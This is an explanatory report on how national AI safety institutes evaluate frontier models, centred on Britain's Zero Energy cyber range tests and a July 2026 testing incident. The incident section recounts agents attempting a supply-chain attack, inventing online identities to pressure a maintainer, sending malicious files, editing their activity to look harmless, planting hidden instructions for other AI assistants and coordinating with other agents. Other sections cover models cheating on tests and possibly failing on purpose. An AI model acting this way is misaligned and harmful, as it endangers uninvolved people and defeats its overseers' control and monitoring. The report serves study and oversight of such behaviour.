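# How national AI safety institutes test models, and why they cannot run every test that is needed

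## What the institutes are and what they are asked to test

A national AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, Australia, Germany and the European Union have since set up similar bodies under various names. The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They do this through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on its answers.

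Most institutes want to test models before their public release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. But apart from the EU's AI Office, which is also a regulator, they generally have no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Even when developers cooperate, no institute can run every test worth running.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 nearly all testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them. The week before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that developers should not be "marking their own homework", because they are competing to build the best models quickest. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

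Sunak decided against legislation for the time being, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he put money into expertise inside government, starting with £100 million for a taskforce that later became the institute. Kore and Dhawan date the taskforce to April 2023 in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. They also report that Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, to make a voluntary promise of access to their models before release.

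The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of the session, records that governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that outsiders carry out some of those tests. Governments also planned to invest in their own capacity and to share results where it was safe. The agreement was a statement of intent and created no legal duties. Sunak had invited China to the summit, but neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese developer is listed as a participant in the testing session.

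Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The paper also set limits that most later institutes share. The institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions, and does not aim to declare any system "safe". The government set the last limit because evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work.

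### The institutes and their changes of name

The British institute kept its original name for fifteen months, until the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (still AISI) in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. At the same time, the institute gained a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

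Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which said the institute would evaluate biased outputs and systemic discrimination, among other things. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the narrower remit could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". In July 2026 the government broke up the science and technology department, which AISI was part of, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

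The American institute has had three names. The government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its writing. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

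The American centre's job has changed more than its abbreviation suggests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as a point of contact for industry that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also examines foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. NIST (2026) listed the focus areas that the centre's chief of staff presented in March 2026: the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. Testing was not listed as a separate aim, though it serves several of these.

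Japan followed with an institute in early 2024, and Singapore made an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, its institute. Canada and South Korea opened institutes later that year. France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025 to coordinate its existing agencies. Australia announced an institute in November 2025. The EU placed a safety unit inside its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act and can therefore demand information and impose penalties.

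Germany was late to set up an institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) dates the government's decision to 8 June 2026 and describes the new body's scope as unsettled. The institute started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Three days later, Wählisch (2026) wrote in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that four cities were still competing to host it, and that the open questions about its mandate mattered far more than its location.

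Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link these bodies in an international network, which has run joint tests. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### What an evaluation measures

Evaluations fall into three broad kinds. Tests of dangerous ability measure how much harm a model could do, or help someone do, without safeguards. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get that help from the version the public uses. Testers act as attackers and try to talk or trick the model past its refusals and filters. Behaviour tests look at what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it. A result of one kind can mislead without the others. For example, a model that knows a lot about pathogens is less worrying with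 strong safeguards than with weak ones, and a model that can do little harm needs few safeguards.

The risk areas have stayed fairly stable since 2023, at least in the security-minded part of the work:

- Cyber: whether a model can find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them.
- Biology and chemistry: whether it can help someone make or use a weapon. Testers cannot try the real thing, so they use harmless tasks that call for similar skills, and then have to show that the substitute is a fair one.
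- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself to other machines, resist correction or speed up the building of more powerful AI.
- Influence on people: whether it can manipulate beliefs or persuade on a large scale. This area has survived the narrowing of AISI's remit, and the AI Security Institute has published large experiments on how chatbots persuade.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several techniques for testing a model within an area. The cheapest is an automated question set. The model answers the questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote, after the testers have checked its grades against human ones. In agent tests, the testers give the model tools and let it work through a long task by itself, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must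 find a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model, either step by step through a fixed scenario or from an open goal such as "make a lot of money". The most laborious technique is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

AISI arranged these techniques in three tiers, so that a worrying result in a quick test triggers a slower one. The first tier, automated testing, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The second adds manual work and some red teaming, and takes another one to two weeks. The third, full red teaming and uplift studies, can take several weeks. AISI called this scheme an ideal it had not yet reached. It also left open how far quick tests can replace slower ones, which matters because if a quick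 test misses a dangerous ability, it won't trigger the slower test that might have found it.

### What most mandates leave out

The institutes concentrate on models and seldom test the ordinary products that companies build on them, such as a bank's customer service assistant, a program that sorts job applications or an app that gives health advice. Such a product adds its own instructions, data and tools to the model. Kore and Dhawan cite a warning from Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute that small changes to such a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. Evaluating the underlying model may therefore provide little information about the product people use. There are limited exceptions, such as the American centre's agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when departments procure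 AI.

Less capable models also tend to escape attention. In its first year, AISI picked models that looked likely to match or beat the best available, judging partly by the computing power used to train them. It conceded that this could miss other models that pose a risk. The British remit stopped covering bias and discrimination in 2025. Institutes of the British type do not certify models, so developers cannot properly advertise a tested model as officially safe.

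### Six conditions for a test

Even inside these limits, a test can happen only if several things are in place at once. Six of them come up again and again:

- Permission: whoever controls the model has to let the testers in, and far enough in. Ordinary access shows only how the finished model answers. A thorough evaluation may call for a version without its safety training, or for a look at the model's internal workings, as the 2024 essay *AI Safety Institutes* on the OECD's website points out.
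- Staff and money: the work takes people who could earn much more at the companies whose models they test. AISI opened an office in San Francisco partly to be near them.
- Computing power: a long agent test means running a large model for hours or days, many times over. Much of the cost lies in elicitation, the effort, tools and computing power that testers spend to get a model's best performance.
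- Time: the developer usually sets the release date. An uplift study of several weeks does not fit into a window of ten days.
- A secure place to run it: some tests involve secret knowledge about weapons, and others set a model to attack computers. The first sort calls for cleared staff and protected rooms, the second for a network from which the model cannot get out.
- A sound method: the test has to measure what its authors think it measures. AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the ceiling of what a model can do, and it raised the possibility that future models might fail a test on purpose.

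An institute that lacks one condition for testing cannot make up for it with more of another. Even a hundred engineers cannot test a model without permission, and a developer's full cooperation is of little use if the institute has no valid way to measure the risk.

Permission to test is the condition that governments could settle by law, and pressure on them to do so has grown. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Permission is hardly an issue for open-weight models, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run and test them. The American centre has assessed several such models from China. However, nobody can recall a published model once people have copied it.

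### How large the job is

Suppose five developers each release eight models a year. An institute wants to test every model in five risk areas, counting biology and chemistry separately, and in three configurations: as released to the public, with its safeguards off, and with tools that let it work independently. That would require 5 × 8 × 5 × 3, or 600, test campaigns a year.

Eight releases a year, or one about every six and a half weeks, is a realistic pace for a busy developer. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over eight weeks later. Five developers is not a high figure either, since ten companies took part in the testing session at Bletchley.

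By AISI's own timings, its lightest tier of testing takes one to two weeks from start to report. If all 600 campaigns received only that tier, they would take 600 to 1,200 weeks in total, so 12 to 23 would have to run at once throughout the year. AISI has grown from 23 technical researchers in its first months to more than 100, probably the largest such staff in any government. Assigning 100 people to these campaigns would allow four to nine for each, but would leave nobody for research, designing new tests or the deeper tiers.

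The sum overstates the burden in one respect, because a single run of an automated suite can cover several risk areas, so the lightest campaigns share much of their work. Red teaming and uplift studies, which support the strongest conclusions, share far less because a specialist in viruses cannot replace a specialist in network intrusion.

### Who is supposed to do the rest

Supporters of the present arrangement answer that no institute has to do the whole job alone. They say the institutes should run the tests that only a government can run well and leave the wider range of tests to others. The British founding paper argued that national security evaluations need a government because they draw on very sensitive knowledge, which a state will not hand to a private tester. The institutes' other advantage is early access to models, and AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to its recruits.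 AISI has also said that it chooses areas where government expertise adds something and where it would not duplicate work done elsewhere.

The second half of the work falls to third-party evaluators, which are neither the model's developer nor a government, and to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing many models. A benchmark takes a long time to build but relatively little time to rerun, so it helps with the large number of model releases. AISI has welcomed the other evaluators because it thinks a problem this hard benefits from several groups trying different approaches.

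Institutes keep some details of their methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the test, but outsiders then have to trust much of the result without being able to check it. Anyone can inspect a public benchmark, but a developer can train a model on the questions, and a high score may then reflect little more than memorization. Independent testers can also keep their questions private, but they need the developer's permission, as the institutes do, and they lack government backing.

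## Britain's cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra: how a government evaluation is run

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the results of the institute's hardest hacking test so far. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

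AISI had most of what a test needs. OpenAI gave it access, the network was closed off from the internet, and the computing cost little. But the method had weaknesses that limit what anyone can conclude from a perfect score.

### Access with the safeguards off

OpenAI gave AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested between 10 and 13 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The whole test took four days, too few for an uplift study. OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, on 17 November, four days after the test ended.

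AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which required OpenAI's cooperation. It wanted to measure how well the models can hack, and a model that refuses to try scores zero however skilled it is.

Refusal rates also differ widely between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If AISI had left the safeguards on, Astra, the more skilled model, would also have refused more often and might have looked weaker than Sol.

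The results therefore do not describe what an ordinary customer can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are more relevant to people who get around the safeguards and to security specialists who are given a version with fewer refusals. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI approves these specialists through a programme called Daybreak and still monitors their use. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had released the model with tighter safeguards than before on higher-risk cyber help.

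Safeguards matter less once similar abilities reach open-weight models, since anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The estimate is based on AISI's reporting that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months.

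### The simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers measure a model's hacking ability. The model gets a goal and some tools, and must plan an attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover from its mistakes without human help. The Zero Energy range imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

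In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy's builders instead followed many standard defensive practices and tried to leave no way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can find and use an attack path by themselves in this kind of network.

Leaving out the planted route makes the test more realistic, because the weaknesses in a real company's network aren't arranged to give attackers a way in. It also makes failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable way in. The Astra models got in, which showed that the task GPT-5.6 Sol failed was possible.

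Another advantage of a planted route is that testers know the steps in advance, which makes partial progress easier to score. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, so a model that stops at step 20 has done better than one that stops at step 5. Partial progress is harder to score without a planted route. The headline results for Zero Energy show only whether each run solved the range.

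Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network gives an attacker fewer openings but is also easier to navigate.

### Runs, scores and costs

AISI repeated the test because language models behave somewhat randomly, so the same model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in eleven of twelve, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the remaining run short.

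| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no solve | no solve |

Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but the median better describes a typical run.

Twelve successes out of twelve show, by the usual statistical standard, that the model succeeds in this range at least 78% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still produce twelve in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.05. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve runs, its failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. The gap between the models is therefore much too large to be luck, but the results do not prove that one always succeeds or that the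 other always fails.

The computing was cheap: at the median prices, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost about $2,000 and GPT-6 Astra's eleven about $4,700. Time was a tighter constraint. AISI had only four days, or 96 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 120 hours in total, since at least six took 15.4 hours or more and none took less than 5.3. AISI must therefore have run some of them at the same time.

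Most of the effort went into building the range, which took five months of specialist work that a bigger computing budget would not have replaced. Two models passed the test completely the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### How the computing budget changes a score

Every agent test limits how long the model may work. Testers can set the limit in hours, dollars or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A model that reaches the limit halfway through a promising attack gets the same mark as one that made no progress. AISI concluded in July 2026 that tests with low computing limits understate a model's ability.

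The Zero Energy costs give an estimate of how large this effect might be. If AISI had stopped every run at $168, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, half of that model's runs would have finished and its score would have fallen from 100% to about 50%. GPT-6 Astra's median was $429, so at most five of its eleven runs would have finished, giving it a score of 45% or less. With a limit just below the cost of the cheapest run, both models would have scored zero and looked no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

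A time limit would have had a similar effect. If AISI had allowed 24 hours for each run, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have solved the range at least half the time, but GPT-6 Astra would have solved it less than half the time. The older model could always break into the network but usually needed more than 24 hours, so a reader who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that it often cannot. This assumes that the models would have worked the same way under a limit, but a model told about the limit might take a quicker approach.

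AISI's earlier tests gave direct evidence of the same effect. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt and that performance was still improving at that limit. A higher limit would probably have raised the published success rates.

Budget can also pay for more attempts. In the same round of tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. If 30% is its true success rate and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ:

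| Attempts | Total budget | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million tokens | 30% |
| 3 | 300 million tokens | 66% |
| 5 | 500 million tokens | 83% |
| 10 | 1 billion tokens | 97% |

An attacker needs to get in only once, so the bottom row may describe the danger better than the top one. But attempts against a real company are not independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

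The budget also matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI acknowledged might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. There is outside evidence that the model is more capable than its score of zero suggests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the challenges rated "hard" and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%, a large gap but much smaller than the one on Zero Energy. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "elite", so GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't mean it can solve every cyber challenge.

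### No defenders and a head start

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network or responding to attacks. AISI accepts that the test therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. This is a large gap, because a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough that someone in a well-run company might notice the intruder and shut it out. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, though that helps only if they react in time.

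The second limit was a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. Security firms often start tests from this position on purpose, because they assume someone will eventually get in, but AISI had wanted to test more than that.

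An attacker starting outside a network must first gain a foothold and then move from there to the target. The perfect scores are mostly evidence about the second step. If a model could gain a foothold in one network out of ten and then always reached its target, it would succeed against 10% of networks. AISI's results do not show how often the model could gain a foothold. The institute plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the range.

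The error is less of a problem for the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access, so that access alone cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded.

The models had no internet access throughout the tests, which put them at a disadvantage because they could not look up documentation or download tools. AISI had often allowed open internet access in cyber tests until agents in a July test acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

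### What AISI and the NCSC concluded

AISI's main conclusion is that the models can compromise a fairly secure network without human help, by routes that nobody planted. It also reported that both Astra models did original security research during the runs, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

The institute considers its results to support OpenAI's own rating of the two models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that level in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit, without human intervention, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero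 Energy is evidence for the second. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a small network counts as a hardened target when it has no defenders and the model has an accidental head start. AISI judges that it does, which is reasonable given the network's design but less so given the conditions during the test.

The NCSC's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* cautioned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the NCSC's basic security standards. It advised organisations to take whatever they can off the internet and to fix flaws in the rest within hours. It also warned that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of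 date. AISI measured an ability and the NCSC turned the result into advice within the same day, which is the kind of use governments had in mind when they set up their own testers.

### The change since April

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in six. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a simulated attack on a better-defended network every time.

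The growth in ability over those seven months is hard to measure because both the models and the range changed, and AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. A proper measurement would require running the same models on both ranges with the same budget. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, so they do not show how Anthropic's or Google's models compare. It intends to test other developers' models on the range.

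Small numbers of runs add to the difficulty. The rise from three to six successes in ten could be due to chance, since two equally able models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only in July, to the Astra models is firmer evidence of rapid progress, because AISI tested them on the same range and the difference was much bigger.

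Further progress will be harder to see on Zero Energy because no model can score above 100%. The two Astra models still differ in speed and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra nearly three times as fast as its predecessor at about 40% of the cost. These measures help defenders estimate how many attacks a criminal could afford, but they are of little use for judging whether a newer model could break into a network that the older one could not.

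### When models cheat

Low budgets make a model look weaker than it is, but cheating can have the opposite effect. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by finding a stored copy of the answer instead of breaking into the system meant to protect it. In a July 2026 test of five models on cyber tasks, all five cheated.

How much cheating changes a score depends on how testers count it. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. An automatic marker that checks only for the right answer gives it 70%. If the testers count the cheated tasks as failures, it gets 40%. If they leave those tasks out, it gets four out of seven, or 57%. Nobody knows whether the model could have honestly solved the three it cheated on, so its real score lies between 40% and 70%.

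Testers therefore have to examine how a model reached its answer, which takes far longer than checking the answer. In an agent test, that can mean reading a record of many hours of work. Another model can do some of the reading, but testers then need to check its judgement too.

Cheating is particularly hard to define in cyber tests, because hacking mostly means getting into systems in ways their builders did not intend. If a range has a planted route, a model that finds a different way through the network has arguably shown more skill than the test required. Attacking the scoring program also takes skill, but it is little evidence of how well a model could attack a company network. Zero Energy avoids part of this problem because it has no intended route, so any real route through the simulated company counts. Testers still have to separate weaknesses in the company's defences from faults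 in the test equipment. The two can easily be confused, as with the setup error that gave all the models access they were not meant to have.

### Does a test give only a lower bound?

AISI describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a common argument about AI evaluations. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. It may have had too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools, or it may have failed on purpose. Since nearly all of these problems lower scores, the argument goes, a model's true ability is at least as high as its score and may be much higher.

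Scores on AISI's earlier ranges were still rising when the token budget ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy but solved some of Irregular's hard challenges. The Astra models solved everything AISI gave them without internet access, so the range could not measure any ability beyond that.

But the argument holds only if the model achieved each success without cheating. In the ten-task example, the automatic score of 70% might be well above what the model can really do. Only the strict score of 40%, which counts every cheated task as a failure, is a safe lower bound.

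The argument also applies only to the conditions of the test. Zero Energy gives a lower bound on what the Astra models can do in a small network with no defenders, starting with partial access. Each of those conditions made the task easier in at least one respect than an attack on a real company. The score can therefore understate what a model could do in the range with more effort, and overstate what it would achieve against a bank with security staff on duty overnight. If a report calls the score a lower bound without naming the conditions, readers may assume it also applies to the bank.

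A model's failures in a test are some evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. If they weren't, no test could ever show that a model is safe enough to release, and developers might fairly ask why they should take part. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly failed a task that two other models completed every time, which is good evidence that it is a weaker hacker than they are. OpenAI had rated it one level below Critical. The evidence is stronger if the score stops rising as testers keep raising the computing budget, because a lack of computing is then less likely to explain the failures. It is never proof, because someone may later find better tools or instructions for the same model.

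Tests like Zero Energy are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. A few genuine successes were enough to show that the Astra models have such an ability. To rule one out, AISI would need larger budgets, several elicitation methods and more time than the four days it had with GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

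## The July 2026 incident that made Britain pause its riskiest tests

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access because, in July, AI agents in one of its hacking exercises had used the live internet to act against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this on 4 August, paused its highest-risk cyber tests and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI had the developers' permission, the staff and the computing power for the July exercise, but the test environment was not secure enough.

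### What the agents did

The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network and ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. Nine of these runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

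| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. This is known as a supply-chain attack, and it can reach everyone who installs the altered software. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

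As part of the same effort, the agent sent real people messages and files intended to make them run malicious code. It also tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might follow them. In behaviour that spanned several runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

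Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and some runs influenced others, so the actions were not 19 separate failures. This also makes it risky to read the table's figures as failure rates. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Chance would rarely produce that gap if the runs were independent, but these runs affected one another.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that some actions had limited effects outside the test. It also wrote that several attempts nearly succeeded. The worst attempts failed because people were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

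### Three days without an alarm

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models.

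The response was quick, but the alarm came up to three days late. It came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, and nobody had built a monitor to follow the agents as they worked. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting such behaviour after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

The agents reached the internet through access that AISI had deliberately given them. They did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed-off environment that separates them from AISI's other systems. The case differs from the OpenAI test earlier in July, in which models found their own way online and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

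### Realistic tests and contained tests

AISI allowed internet access because human attackers have it too. Without the tools and documentation available online, a model may fail a task that it could complete for a criminal, and a government that relies on the low score may prepare too little for the threat. AISI had the developers' cyber filters switched off for the same reason.

The case against open access is that it puts outsiders at risk without their consent. Unlike participants in a human uplift study, the maintainer of the open-source project had not agreed to take part and had no way of knowing that a government test was behind the messages. The benefits of the test went mostly to AISI and the developers.

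Under the July conditions, AISI could expect unsanctioned actions in almost any set of twelve runs with Mythos 5. If 9 in 43 were the model's true rate and runs were independent, about 94% of such sets would include at least one run with unsanctioned actions, since 1 − (34/43)¹² is about 0.94. AISI later gave each Astra model twelve runs on Zero Energy, though the rate could be very different in another test.

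This trade-off gets harder as models improve. A more skilled model can do more with internet access, so testing it offline may understate its ability by more, while testing it online exposes outsiders to a more capable attacker. AISI admitted that it had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

AISI had options between an open internet connection and none. It had granted access mainly so that agents could download tools, which does not require letting them message strangers. Testers can copy tools and documentation into the closed network beforehand, or allow connections only to approved sites. But testers may not foresee which tools a model will need, and some sites that host useful software, such as GitHub, also let users post messages and propose changes to other people's code.

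A model's ability to deceive people is harder to test safely. Many real attacks start with a message that tricks an employee, so a range without people leaves out part of what attackers do. Testers can add simulated employees, but a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently as a result.

The Zero Energy results suggest that containment sometimes has little effect on a model's measured performance. The Astra models already had a perfect success rate, so open access could not have raised it, though it might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. To find out how much a closed test underestimates a model's ability, AISI would have to run the same model on the same range with a closed network and with a safe stand-in for the internet.

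### How much of the blame belongs to the model

AISI accepted that its design choices had helped cause the incident. According to the technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. A model is more likely to try something its testers would have forbidden if it has an impossible task, no stated limits and an open internet connection.

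The faulty prompts do not explain every case, because in some runs the agent had all it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the test. Another possible explanation is that the agent thought the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. AISI could not determine in August whether this was so and described its evidence as mixed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the question for AISI by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

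These findings weaken the excuse considerably. An agent that had honestly mistaken real people for simulated ones should have stopped when it could tell the difference. But the replications were also simulations, so they cannot establish what Mythos 5 would do to people outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by mentioning one.

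People also disagreed over how to describe the event. AISI called it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI did learn something important about Mythos 5, but the exercise was meant to compare two cyber ranges and included no plan for observing this behaviour safely. The discovery depended on an alert from a general security system.

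### The pause and the new rules

AISI promised to make three changes before it resumed its highest-risk cyber evaluations:

- Internet controls: staff must now justify internet access for each test, where cyber tests used to have it as standard. AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations.
- Live monitoring: a system built for the purpose watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
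- Redesigned tests: evaluators assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the task is correctly described and that the model can solve it by the intended route.

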